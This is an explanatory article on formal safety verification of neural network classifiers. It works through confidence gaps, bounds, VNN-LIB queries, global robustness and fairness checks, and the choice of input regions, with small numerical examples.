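# Formal safety verification of deep neural networks: proving an upper bound on the confidence gap over an input region

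## The claim to be proved and the terms it needs

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given set. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, the usual condition is that the answer stays the same. For example, a photograph of a stop sign should still be classified as a stop sign after small changes to its pixels. Developers ordinarily check this by running the network on a finite number of test inputs. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, point out that such tests guarantee nothing about untested inputs, which are nearly all of them. If each of the 784 pixels in a small greyscale picture of a digit can stay the same or move one grey level up or down, there are about 10^374 pictures to test.

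Interest in the problem grew out of a discovery about image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation procedure to look for the smallest change that would alter the answer. They found a hard-to-see change for every network and picture they tried. They made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, classify a series of unrelated pictures as "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) traces more than a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations back to that discovery.

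### The network and its scores

Most work on verification concerns feed-forward networks, in which numbers enter at one end, pass through a series of layers and never loop back. Each neuron in a hidden layer (any layer between the input and the output) takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

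ReLU(t) = max(0, t)

A positive value passes through unchanged and a negative value becomes zero. Training sets the weights and constants. Verification starts after training, so the network is an ordinary mathematical function with fixed coefficients.

The last layer produces one number for each class. This raw score is the class's logit, written z_i(x) for class i and input x, and the network chooses the class with the largest logit. Many networks then apply the softmax function, which turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

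p_i(x) = exp(z_i(x)) / (exp(z_1(x)) + ... + exp(z_m(x)))

Here m is the number of classes, and p_i(x) is the network's confidence in class i. The ordinary meaning of "confidence" is misleading here, because a confidence of 99 per cent does not mean that the network is right 99 times in 100. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, 2020) uses "confidence" for either the logit or the probability, so a reader has to check which one a given result concerns.

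### The gap, the region and the property

Let c be the class that the network ought to choose and let i be any rival. The confidence gap of i over c is

g_i(x) = z_i(x) − z_c(x)

The confidence gap is negative when the intended class has the highest score. Some authors prefer the margin, which is the gap with its sign reversed, so that a positive margin is safe.

The confidence gap g_i(x) is a difference of logits rather than probabilities. The softmax probabilities of class i and the intended class c have the same denominator, so their ratio simplifies to p_i(x) / p_c(x) = exp(g_i(x)). The gap is therefore negative exactly when the intended class has the higher probability. Using logits does not change whether the property holds, and it means the verifier does not have to handle softmax, which is non-linear.

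A gap belongs to a single input. A safety claim needs an input region R, an exactly defined set of inputs, such as all pictures whose pixels differ from those of a reference picture by no more than a fixed amount. The claim is that g_i(x) < 0 for every rival i and every x in R. One number sums this up, the largest gap:

G = the maximum of g_i(x) over all rivals i ≠ c and all x in R

The property holds exactly when G is below zero. Some input attains the maximum because the regions in use are closed and bounded and the networks are continuous. The inequality is strict because a tie gives no clear answer.

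A negative upper bound on G is enough to prove the property, so G itself need not be computed. Suppose a calculation shows that G cannot exceed some number U. If U is −0.1, every gap in the region is at most −0.1 and the property is proved, even if the true maximum is far lower. If U is +0.1, the property remains undecided, because a rival may overtake the intended class somewhere in the region or the bound may be too loose.

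A person must choose the intended class and the input region before a verifier can calculate anything. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) takes the intended class to be the true label of a reference input, whereas *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) takes it to be the class the network assigns to that input. The two definitions can give different results when the network misclassifies the reference input. For example, a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and makes the same mistake on every nearby image, is safe by Huang and colleagues' definition but unsafe by Kwiatkowska and Zhang's. For the region, Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that a human would put every point in the same class. If that assumption is false, a network proved to give the same answer throughout the region must be wrong at some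 points in it.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes is enough to show all of this in numbers. Its hidden layer is the first layer of a worked example in Kwiatkowska and Zhang:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

The output layer computes a logit for each of two classes, A and B:

z_A = h1 − h2 + 2.5
z_B = 2 h1

The intended class is A, and the region is the square in which x1 and x2 each run from −1 to 1. There is only one rival, so there is only one gap to consider:

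g(x) = z_B − z_A = h1 + h2 − 2.5

The table gives its value at five points of the square.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | z_A | z_B | Gap | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 | 92.4% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 81.8% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 62.2% |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 62.2% |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 62.2% |

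Class A wins at all five points, but this doesn't prove that it wins everywhere else in the square. We can find the true maximum by considering four cases, according to which of the two ReLUs receive a positive input.

- If neither input is positive, h1 + h2 = 0.
- If only x1 + x2 is positive, h1 + h2 = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.
- If only x1 − x2 is positive, h1 + h2 = x1 − x2, which is also at most 2.
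- If both are positive, h1 + h2 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2 x1, which is again at most 2.

So h1 + h2 never exceeds 2 in the square, and the gap never exceeds 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. The gap equals −0.5 at every point on the edge where x1 = 1, including (1, 0), so this is the largest gap, and the property holds.

If the constant in z_A were 1.5 instead of 2.5, the same argument would give a largest gap of +0.5, and the property would be false. Class A would still win by 1.5 at the centre, but the point (1, 0) would be a counterexample, an input in the region at which the property fails.

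The hand calculation worked because two ReLUs allow only four cases. Each additional ReLU can double that number, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Practical verifiers have to avoid checking each one individually.

### Bounds from below and from above

Running the network at any point of the region gives a lower bound on the largest gap, G, because the maximum is at least as large as the gap at that point. Evaluating the centre of the square shows that G is at least −2.5. Trying (0.5, 0.5) raises this bound to −1.5, and trying (1, 0) raises it to −0.5. This last value is in fact the maximum, but these evaluations can't establish that because they don't rule out a higher value at an untried point.

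A verifier instead computes an upper bound on G. In the example, a crude method is to bound each logit separately. Over the square, z_B is at most 4 and z_A is at least 0.5, so the gap is at most 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. This bound is correct but useless. Both limits are exact, but z_B reaches 4 at (1, 1) while z_A falls to 0.5 at (1, −1), and no input is at both corners. The gap is treated as a single quantity because much of h1 cancels when one logit is subtracted from the other, and bounding the logits separately loses that cancellation.

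Writing L for the best value found by search and U for the verifier's bound, the truth always satisfies

L ≤ G ≤ U

After the search and the crude calculation, L is −0.5 and U is 3.5. The interval contains zero, so the question is still open. No point of the square has a gap above −0.5, so only a tighter upper bound can settle it, not further searching. If a network is unsafe, no correct upper bound will fall below zero, but finding a point with a gap of zero or more settles the question.

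*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) sorts verification methods by the guarantee they offer. Some methods either confirm that a property holds or return a counterexample. Others return a one-sided bound, or lower and upper bounds that converge. The survey also includes statistical guarantees, which limit the error of a claim without fully proving it. An upper bound below zero on the confidence gap is a one-sided guarantee, and it is enough to prove the safety claim.

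### What a verifier may answer

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns "holds" if it has proved the property, "violated" if it has found a counterexample, and "unknown" if it has done neither, either because its bound was too loose or because it ran out of time.

A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" for a property that is false. Soundness is indispensable but weak on its own, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every property it accepts. It may accept only ReLU networks, or only conditions that are linear in the outputs. Within those limits, a complete verifier would prove the example safe however loose its first bound was, while an incomplete one might stop at a bound of 3.5 and return "unknown".

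Singh and colleagues describe the leading verifiers as incomplete in general. The verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Incomplete verifiers run faster by leaving some cases undecided. An "unknown" result from one of them is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

Of the two definite answers, a counterexample is also easier to confirm than "holds". Anyone can run the network once on the reported input and see which class it predicts. "Holds" is a claim about infinitely many inputs, so a single run cannot confirm it.

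### Where the approach came from

Formal verification of neural networks is slightly older than the discovery of adversarial examples. In 2010, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* described what Pulina and Tacchella believed to be the first formal verification of a machine-learning technique of this kind. Their network had three hidden neurons and used the six joint angles of an industrial robot arm to predict the position of the arm's tip along one axis. All the training data lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, and the typical error was about 2.4 centimetres, which they considered very satisfactory. Their tool still found joint angles for which the prediction fell outside 0.55 metres, and the tightest limit it could prove was 0.575 metres. The claim had the same form as the one above, a limit on the output for every possible input, although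 this problem had no classes or rivals.

Huang and colleagues brought the idea to image classifiers in 2016. Earlier measures of a classifier's quality were mostly averages, such as the chance of an error on a typical picture. Huang and colleagues asked whether an individual decision was safe, meaning that the class stays constant over a region around one picture. They divided the region into finitely many steps so that a program could search all of it.

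In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended a standard algorithm for linear constraints to handle ReLUs, and applied it to 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier dedicated tools had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete.

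*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) proves a theorem that reduces safety to a condition on a single number. That number is an upper bound, computed to within a stated error, on the largest difference over the region between any class's confidence and that of the class chosen at the original input. The network is safe if and only if this bound is at most zero. The bound can equal zero because the maximum includes the chosen class, whose difference from itself is always zero. The definition of G excludes that class, so the corresponding test requires a bound below zero.

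One of their experiments used a picture of a handwritten zero in which eight pixels could take any value. The network's confidence in "0" was 99.95 per cent for the original picture. Using a limit on how fast the network's output can change, a tool computed that the confidence in "0" could not fall below 74.36 per cent. The confidences in the other nine digits could therefore total at most 25.64 per cent, so none could be higher than the confidence in "0".

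## Writing a property that can be checked

Before a verifier can bound anything, the network's desired behavior must be written as a numerical condition. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define a property in general as a precondition on the input paired with a postcondition on the output. The property holds if every input that meets the precondition produces an output that meets the postcondition. The precondition defines the input region, and choosing that region well is a separate problem. The postcondition states what the network should do there.

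### One inequality for each rival

For a classifier with m classes, "the class does not change" means that all m − 1 confidence gaps are negative at every input in the region. A digit classifier has nine such inequalities and the two-class example has one.

Verifiers usually work with the opposite statement. A single failed inequality at a single input breaks the property, so, with the rivals numbered from 1, a counterexample is an input in the region for which

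g_1(x) ≥ 0 or g_2(x) ≥ 0 or ... or g_(m−1)(x) ≥ 0

The "and" between the inequalities has become an "or", and "less than" has become "at least", so a tie counts as a failure. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that every specification in the competition defines a counterexample, so the tools' answers are easy to misread. "Unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no counterexample exists and the property holds, while "sat" means that the property fails.

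Writing "and" in place of "or" would be a serious mistake, because the query would then describe an input at which all nine rival classes score at least as high as the intended class. Such inputs are much rarer than those at which at least one rival does, so a verifier could correctly answer "unsat" for a network that misclassifies many inputs in the region. Checking the verifier would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the property.

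### VNN-LIB

Most verifiers read the network from one file and the property from another. The network file is usually in ONNX, a common format for trained networks, and the property file is in a language designed for the purpose, VNN-LIB. After a line with the version number, the query for the running example looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Z real [2]))
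(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0]  1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1]  1.0))
(assert (>= Z[1] Z[0]))
```

Operators come before their arguments. Indexing starts at zero, so X[0] is x1, Z[0] is z_A and Z[1] is z_B. The first four assertions define the square, and the last requires B to score at least as high as A. The largest gap in the square is −0.5, so no input satisfies all five assertions and the correct answer is "unsat". With a third class, the last line would become `(assert (or (>= Z[1] Z[0]) (>= Z[2] Z[0])))`.

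This is version 2.0 of the language, which Matthew Daggitt announced on *vnn-list*, the field's Google Groups mailing list, on 14 December 2025. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that solvers adopted incompatible variants of it. Version 1.0 also assumed a single network with one input and one output. People worked around this by merging several networks into one file, so the network they verified was not the one they would later run.

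Version 2.0 requires a number type for every input and output. The type `float32` refers to the rounded arithmetic that computers use, whereas `real` lets the solver treat the arithmetic as exact. Many solvers already did this implicitly. Roy and colleagues accept that a result for `real` may be unsound for the deployed network, but whoever writes the query now has to choose `real` explicitly.

A query can also contain several networks. The declaration `equal-to` marks a second copy of the same network, and `isomorphic-to` marks a network with the same structure but different weights, such as a compressed version of the original. The solver can then reuse results from one copy when it analyses the other. Other declarations give access to values in the hidden layers.

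Conditions may use addition, subtraction and multiplication, and multiplying two variables makes a condition nonlinear. Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations as new in version 2.0, while Roy and colleagues write that the arithmetic is the same as in 1.0. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so what it allowed depended partly on the tool. Neither version has exponentials or trigonometric functions, so in one competition benchmark, on electric power grids, the designers had to build the sines and cosines of the physical constraints into the network.

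Every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had a 2.0 version. Four benchmarks in the extended track existed only in 2.0, and fewer tools supported them. Depending on the benchmark, two to five of the thirteen tools solved at least one query.

### From gaps to a confidence threshold

Requiring only that the class stay the same may still be too weak. If a system acts on a classification only when the confidence exceeds 90 per cent, its designers may want a proof that the confidence stays above that level. VNN-LIB cannot express softmax, but bounds on the gaps are enough to prove this.

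Take the softmax formula for p_c, the confidence in the intended class. Dividing its top and bottom by exp(z_c) turns the intended class's term into 1 and each rival's term into exp(z_i − z_c), which is exp(g_i). Therefore

p_c = 1 / (1 + sum over rivals of exp(g_i))

The confidence falls when any gap rises. If a verifier proves that each gap g_i is at most U_i throughout the region, then everywhere in it

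p_c ≥ 1 / (1 + sum over rivals of exp(U_i))

The running example has only one gap, which is at most −0.5, so the confidence in A is at least 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 62.2 per cent. The network reaches this value at (1, 0), so this lower bound cannot be raised.

Suppose instead that a network has ten classes and a verifier proves that every gap is at most −3. Each of the nine rivals adds at most exp(−3), about 0.0498, so together they add at most 0.448. The confidence is therefore at least 1/1.448, or 69.1 per cent. It is that low only if all nine gaps equal −3. If one gap were −3 and the others were far lower, the confidence would be about 95.3 per cent.

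The calculation also runs backwards. For a confidence of at least κ with m classes, it is sufficient that every gap is at most

log((1 − κ) / (κ(m − 1)))

For ten classes and κ = 0.9, this is −4.39. The query would search for an input at which some gap exceeds −4.39. If the answer is "unsat", the confidence is proved to be at least 90 per cent throughout the region. If the answer is "sat", the confidence at the reported input may still be above 90 per cent, because a single rival with a gap of −3 is not enough to bring it below that level. Running the network on that input shows whether it is a real counterexample.

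Bounding softmax directly can give a higher confidence floor when different rival classes come closest at different inputs. Suppose there are three classes and one input x between −1 and 1, and the two rivals have gaps of −3 + 2x and −3 − 2x. Each gap has a maximum of −1, so the formula gives a floor of 1/(1 + 2 exp(−1)), or 57.6 per cent. But the first gap reaches its maximum at x = 1 and the second at x = −1, and when one gap is −1 the other is −5. The true minimum confidence is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−1) + exp(−5)), or 72.7 per cent. A method that bounds the sum of the exponentials can get close to that figure, but it has to handle nonlinear functions.

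With two classes, bounding the confidence directly gains nothing, because the confidence depends on a single gap. The direct bound can be much looser if it is computed from separate bounds on the logits. In the running example, z_B is at most 4 and z_A is at least 0.5, which would give a lower bound on the confidence of only 2.9 per cent.

A confidence floor also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling every weight and constant in the last layer of the running example would double the gap and raise the floor from 62.2 to 73.1 per cent, without changing how the network classifies any input. A higher floor is therefore weak evidence that one network is safer than another.

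### Other conditions on the output

Some of the most useful properties concern an answer that the network must never give. The standard examples come from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Katz and colleagues verified its 45 prototype networks, each of which has 300 neurons in six layers. The five inputs to each network describe the state of the two aircraft, and the five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, which are "no conflict" and four kinds of turn.

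In these networks the lowest score wins, so the sign of the gap reverses. If s_c is the score of the intended advisory, s_c − s_i must stay negative, instead of s_i − s_c as in a normal classifier. The network never chooses advisory k, for example "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, if no input in the region satisfies s_k ≤ s_j for every other advisory j. The query now joins the inequalities with "and", because k is chosen only if no other advisory scores lower. Finding one advisory that scores lower than k throughout the region would be enough for a proof, but different advisories may do so in different parts of the region.

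The benchmark has ten ACAS Xu properties. Four of them apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 queries. Three tools settled every query in VNN-COMP 2026. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

An output range is simpler, and it suits networks that estimate a quantity. A Collins Aerospace benchmark uses networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Some of its properties require the estimate to stay between two limits whenever the readings lie in given ranges. A counterexample is an input in those ranges for which the estimate falls outside the limits.

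A network is monotonic in an input if its output never falls, or never rises, as that input increases. Networks that help a database predict how many records a search will return, for example, should give a larger estimate for a larger input. A counterexample is a pair of inputs, one no larger than the other, whose outputs are in the wrong order, so the query needs two copies of the network. In the running example, the gap h1 + h2 − 2.5 never falls as x1 rises, because neither hidden neuron's value falls. The gap is not monotonic in x2, because it falls from −1.5 at (0, −1) to −2.5 at (0, 0), then rises to −1.5 at (0, 1).

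VNN-COMP 2026 included 50 monotonicity queries on ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a counterexample to every one. Ordinary training does not enforce monotonicity, although people often expect it.

Object detection needs a more complicated condition. The competition's version of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, divides an image into a 13 by 13 grid and proposes five boxes in each cell, for a total of 845. The property requires at least one box to identify the original object with a score above a preset threshold, however the image changes within the allowed limits. A counterexample is an image within those limits for which all 845 boxes fail, either because the score is too low or because the class is wrong. The property permits any number of extra boxes around objects that are not there, so ruling those out would require another condition.

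A property can also tolerate some errors. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, describe a robot that reads road signs. Confusing "stop" with "yield" is less dangerous than reading either as a speed limit, so the method groups the two signs together and checks whether the answer stays within the group. In their example, the score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3 and the score for "yield" between 2 and 4. These ranges overlap, so they don't establish which sign scores higher, but a verifier may still be able to exclude every sign outside the group. A verifier cannot check the choice of groups, which Marzari and colleagues acknowledge reflects the analyst's judgement.

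### Properties of the whole input space

All the classification properties so far concern one region, often a small one around a reference input, and a proof for that region does not cover inputs outside it. Global robustness, in its simplest form, covers the whole input space by requiring any two inputs that are close together to have the same class. No useful classifier satisfies this requirement.

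The reason is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the network switches from one class to another. In the variant of the running example where the constant in z_A is 1.5, the gap is h1 + h2 − 1.5. At (0.74, 0) the gap is −0.02 and class A wins, while at (0.76, 0) it is +0.02 and class B wins. Choosing a smaller distance doesn't help, because two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close. If the inputs vary continuously, only a network that assigns every input the same class can satisfy the requirement.

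*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) solves this by ignoring inputs on which the network has low confidence. For every pair of inputs x and x' that are close enough together, if the confidence at x is above a threshold κ, then x' must have the same class as x, whatever the confidence at x'.

Suppose that two inputs to the variant network are "close" if each coordinate differs by at most 0.1. Then h1 + h2, and therefore the gap, can differ by at most 0.2 between them. An input whose gap is below −0.2 or above +0.2 cannot have a neighbour in the other class. A gap of 0.2 in either direction corresponds to a confidence of 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), so the network is globally robust for thresholds of 55.0 per cent and above. For any lower threshold, a counterexample exists near the boundary.

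#### Checking pairs with two copies

To check the property automatically, Athavale and colleagues combine two copies of the network into one larger network. They then search for two close inputs where the first copy classifies its input with confidence above κ and the second copy assigns its input a different class. They repeat the search for each possible class of the first input. An ordinary verifier can do this search, and they used Marabou, which is complete for piecewise-linear networks such as those with ReLUs.

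Softmax is not piecewise linear, so they approximate it. If g is the largest gap at an input and n is the number of classes, then

1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(g)) ≤ p_c ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(g))

These limits gave 69.1 and 95.3 per cent for ten classes and a gap of −3. Both depend on a single number, and Athavale and colleagues replace the remaining curve with 35 straight segments. Apart from the small error of the segments, the two limits can differ by as much as (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², which is zero for two classes, about 0.17 for three and 0.5 for ten. The method is therefore practical only for networks with few outputs, and Athavale and colleagues put the maximum at five.

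They tested four networks of up to 50 neurons, each trained on a public dataset about people. To find the smallest confidence threshold above which each network was globally robust, they started at 0.5 and repeatedly halved the remaining interval, to the nearest 0.05. The threshold was 0.75 for the German Credit network, which sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks, and 0.5 for the networks trained on the other three datasets (income, law school results and reoffending).

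The low thresholds for the income and law school networks exclude only ties, because these networks have two classes and the winning class always has a confidence of at least 0.5. By the argument about decision boundaries, a network can pass such a test over a connected set of inputs only if it gives the same answer for all of them. These two results may therefore mean little more than that the networks hardly ever change their answer.

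The same method can test fairness by requiring the two inputs to differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and be close in everything else. The German Credit network passed for both gender and age at a threshold of 0.5. The network trained on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, failed for gender at every threshold tried. For ethnicity, it failed at 0.5 and 0.99 and passed only at 0.999.

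COMPAS has three classes, so a reported counterexample might have come from the softmax approximation. Athavale and colleagues ran the real network on their counterexample and found a confidence of 0.969. They concluded that the network is fair with respect to ethnicity at confidences above 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, but could not decide the range between. Changing only a person's ethnicity may therefore change a prediction made with nearly 97 per cent confidence.

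A high confidence threshold makes the property easier to satisfy, and a network whose confidence never reaches the threshold passes automatically. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway. A reader of such a result still needs to know for how many real inputs the network's confidence exceeds the threshold.

#### Thresholds in logits, and larger networks

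Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, avoid softmax by defining "class confidence" as a margin, the class's score minus the highest score of any other class. They look for the smallest margin at which a given kind of change, such as a shift in brightness or a black patch, can no longer alter the class. In the variant network above, with changes of up to 0.1 in each coordinate, that margin would be 0.2.

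Their tool, VHAGaR, computes a lower and an upper bound on this number and narrows the interval between them for as long as it runs. In one test, a 3 by 3 black square covered the centre of a handwritten digit, and the value to find was the margin for "2" above which the square cannot change the answer to "3". VHAGaR found the exact value within the three-hour limit. Marabou's interval was still 86.6 wide, and methods that only sampled inputs gave about a third of the true value. Across all the experiments, the width of VHAGaR's interval averaged 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. The image classifiers in these tests had many more inputs than the four networks of Athavale and colleagues. The widths are in logits, however, so the same width can mean different things for different networks.

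Later work has extended the confidence-based approach to other kinds of networks and solvers. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) encodes global robustness and fairness for networks made of logic gates, so that a solver for true-or-false formulas can check them. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) splits the problem into cases to verify properties that relate several runs of a network, with global robustness as its main example.

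The largest increase in network size comes from tracking the difference between the two runs directly. In the variant network, each copy's gap can range from −1.5 to 0.5. Subtracting one range from the other gives a limit of 2 on the difference between the gaps, but the true limit for close inputs is 0.2. Separate ranges lose the information that the inputs are close, just as separate bounds on two logits lose their cancellation. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, keep that information by carrying a bound on the difference through every layer. They report that the earlier confidence-based method reached 15 ReLUs, while their tool, TwoSafe, handles networks with 500 ReLUs in a layer, networks with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs.

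The property also has a weaker, symmetric version, in which a pair counts as a counterexample only if both inputs have high confidence and their classes differ. For the variant network, this lowers the threshold from 55.0 to 52.5 per cent, because the gap would have to stretch from high confidence in one class to high confidence in the other. The weaker property allows a small change to turn a confident answer into a different, unconfident one. That is acceptable if a person reviews every low-confidence answer, which is the intended use. If the system acts on all its answers, the original property is the right one.

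### Wishes that have no formula

The makers of a self-driving car would like to know that its network recognises every pedestrian. This property requires that, for every image that shows a pedestrian, at least one box has the class "pedestrian" and a score above the threshold. The postcondition is no harder to write than the one for YOLO. The precondition is the obstacle, because nobody has a formula in pixel values that is true exactly when an image shows a pedestrian. Anyone who had such a formula could use it as a perfect pedestrian detector and would have little reason to train a network.

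The same difficulty affects global properties. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen count every possible array of pixels as an input, including meaningless noise. They note that the property could in theory be restricted to meaningful images, but that there is generally no formal description of those images. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe road sign recognition as a complex problem even to specify, although regulations define the signs, and show a real sign in Alaska as an example.

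ACAS Xu largely avoids the problem because its inputs are physical quantities, which have a meaning that a single pixel of a photograph lacks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) presents it as the best illustration of domain-specific properties, which rest on the presumed meaning of the data. For example, "the other aircraft is far away" is an inequality on one input, and an engineer can say which advisory would be wrong in that case.

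For images and text, people therefore check a narrower property than the one they want. Usually a person labels one image, and the property requires the network to give the same label throughout a region around it. One chatbot benchmark starts from the requirement that a chatbot admit to being a machine when asked. Its designers collected such questions, generated rewordings of each, converted every sentence into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing the results. A verifier can prove that a small classifier recognises the question throughout the box, but a rewording that nobody generated may lie outside it.

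Another approach is to generate the images with a second network. In one benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a distance set by one of its inputs, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The correct distance is then a number in the query, so it is easy to write the condition that the estimate must be close to it. The proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, and it assumes that the generator places the vehicle at the requested distance.

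## Choosing the input region

Nobody can write a formula for all images of a pedestrian, so most queries about image classifiers use a set that is easy to write, a box around one test image. For a reference image x0 with n values and a radius ε (epsilon), the box is

B(x0, ε) = {x : |x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε for every i from 1 to n}

Each value can move by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and developers often divide them by 255 so that the network's inputs run from 0 to 1. A radius ε of 8/255, about 0.031, then allows a change of eight levels, so a value stored as 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Ladner and colleagues give radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255 for VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks that use small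 colour photographs.

### How norms measure a change

A norm turns a change to many values into a single number. The box uses the L-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute change to any one value. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The table compares the three norms on a 3,072-value image.

| Norm | Definition | One value moves from 0 to 1 | Every value moves by 8/255 |
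|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 1 | 96.4 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of the squared changes | 1 | 1.74 |
| L-infinity | Largest absolute change | 1 | 0.031 |

A box of radius 8/255 includes a faint change to the whole picture but excludes changing a single value from 0 to 1, such as the red value of one pixel. An L2 ball of radius 1 does the opposite. Some researchers also measure a change by the number of pixels it alters, regardless of how much each one changes. Wu shows a traffic sign where changing one pixel switches the network's answer from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight". A proof for a small box would not rule out the same error caused by a speck of mud.

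The choice of norm also changes the distance to the nearest counterexample. In the running example, class A leads by 1.5 at the point (0, 1). The nearest tie is 0.75 away in L-infinity and 1.06 away in L2, both at (0.75, 1.75). In L1 it is 1.25 away, at (1.25, 1).

A proof in one norm gives a weaker proof in another. Suppose a verifier proves that no change of L2 size up to 0.5 alters the class of a 3,072-value image. Moving every value by 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009, gives a change of L2 size 0.5. The largest L∞ box inside the L2 ball therefore has a radius of only about 2.3/255.

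### When the label changes inside the box

Using a box assumes that every image in it deserves the same label. Some evidence supports this for small radii. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the L-infinity distance from each image in four standard datasets to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distances were three to seven times the radii in common use. In SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the minimum was 0.094 after three bad examples were removed, and the usual radius is 0.031. Boxes of that radius around two differently labelled training images therefore can't overlap.

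*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) cites this result but applies the factor of three to seven to half the distance between the images, which makes the separation look twice as large as it was. The measurement also covers only images in the datasets. Even if two of these are far apart, an ambiguous image outside the datasets can lie close to one of them.

Large radii do break the assumption that every input in the box belongs to the same class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered images of handwritten digits so that people would read a different digit, but kept each image inside the box around the original. Their program took digits of other classes, rotated and shifted them slightly, and picked the one closest to the original as a basis for the new image. They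 also made some images by hand. They counted an image as a success if more than 70 per cent of the people who labelled it agreed on a new digit.

At a radius of 0.3, the program succeeded for 21 per cent of images and the manual method for 26 per cent. At 0.4, the program succeeded for 37 per cent and the manual method for 88 per cent. One network was proved to give the correct, constant answer at radius 0.4 for 87 per cent of the test images. It agreed with people on 60 per cent of the images altered by the program and 12 per cent of those altered by hand. The proofs were valid, but they guaranteed that the network would keep giving the old label to images that now showed another digit.

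At a radius of 0.5, the assumption fails for every pair of classes. A grey image with every pixel value at 0.5 is within 0.5 of any image, so the boxes around a "3" and an "8" both contain it, and no network can give it both labels.

No single radius avoids the problem, because pixel distance does not reliably reflect changes in what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm left the bird easy to recognise. An L2 ball around the original photograph that is large enough to include the noisy image also includes the pineapple image. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

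### Regions based on physical quantities and generated inputs

Even when every image in a box should have the same label, the box excludes most of the images a camera will record. If a stop sign is photographed again from one step to the left, pixel values along the sign's edges change by far more than eight levels. Several VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks therefore use other kinds of region.

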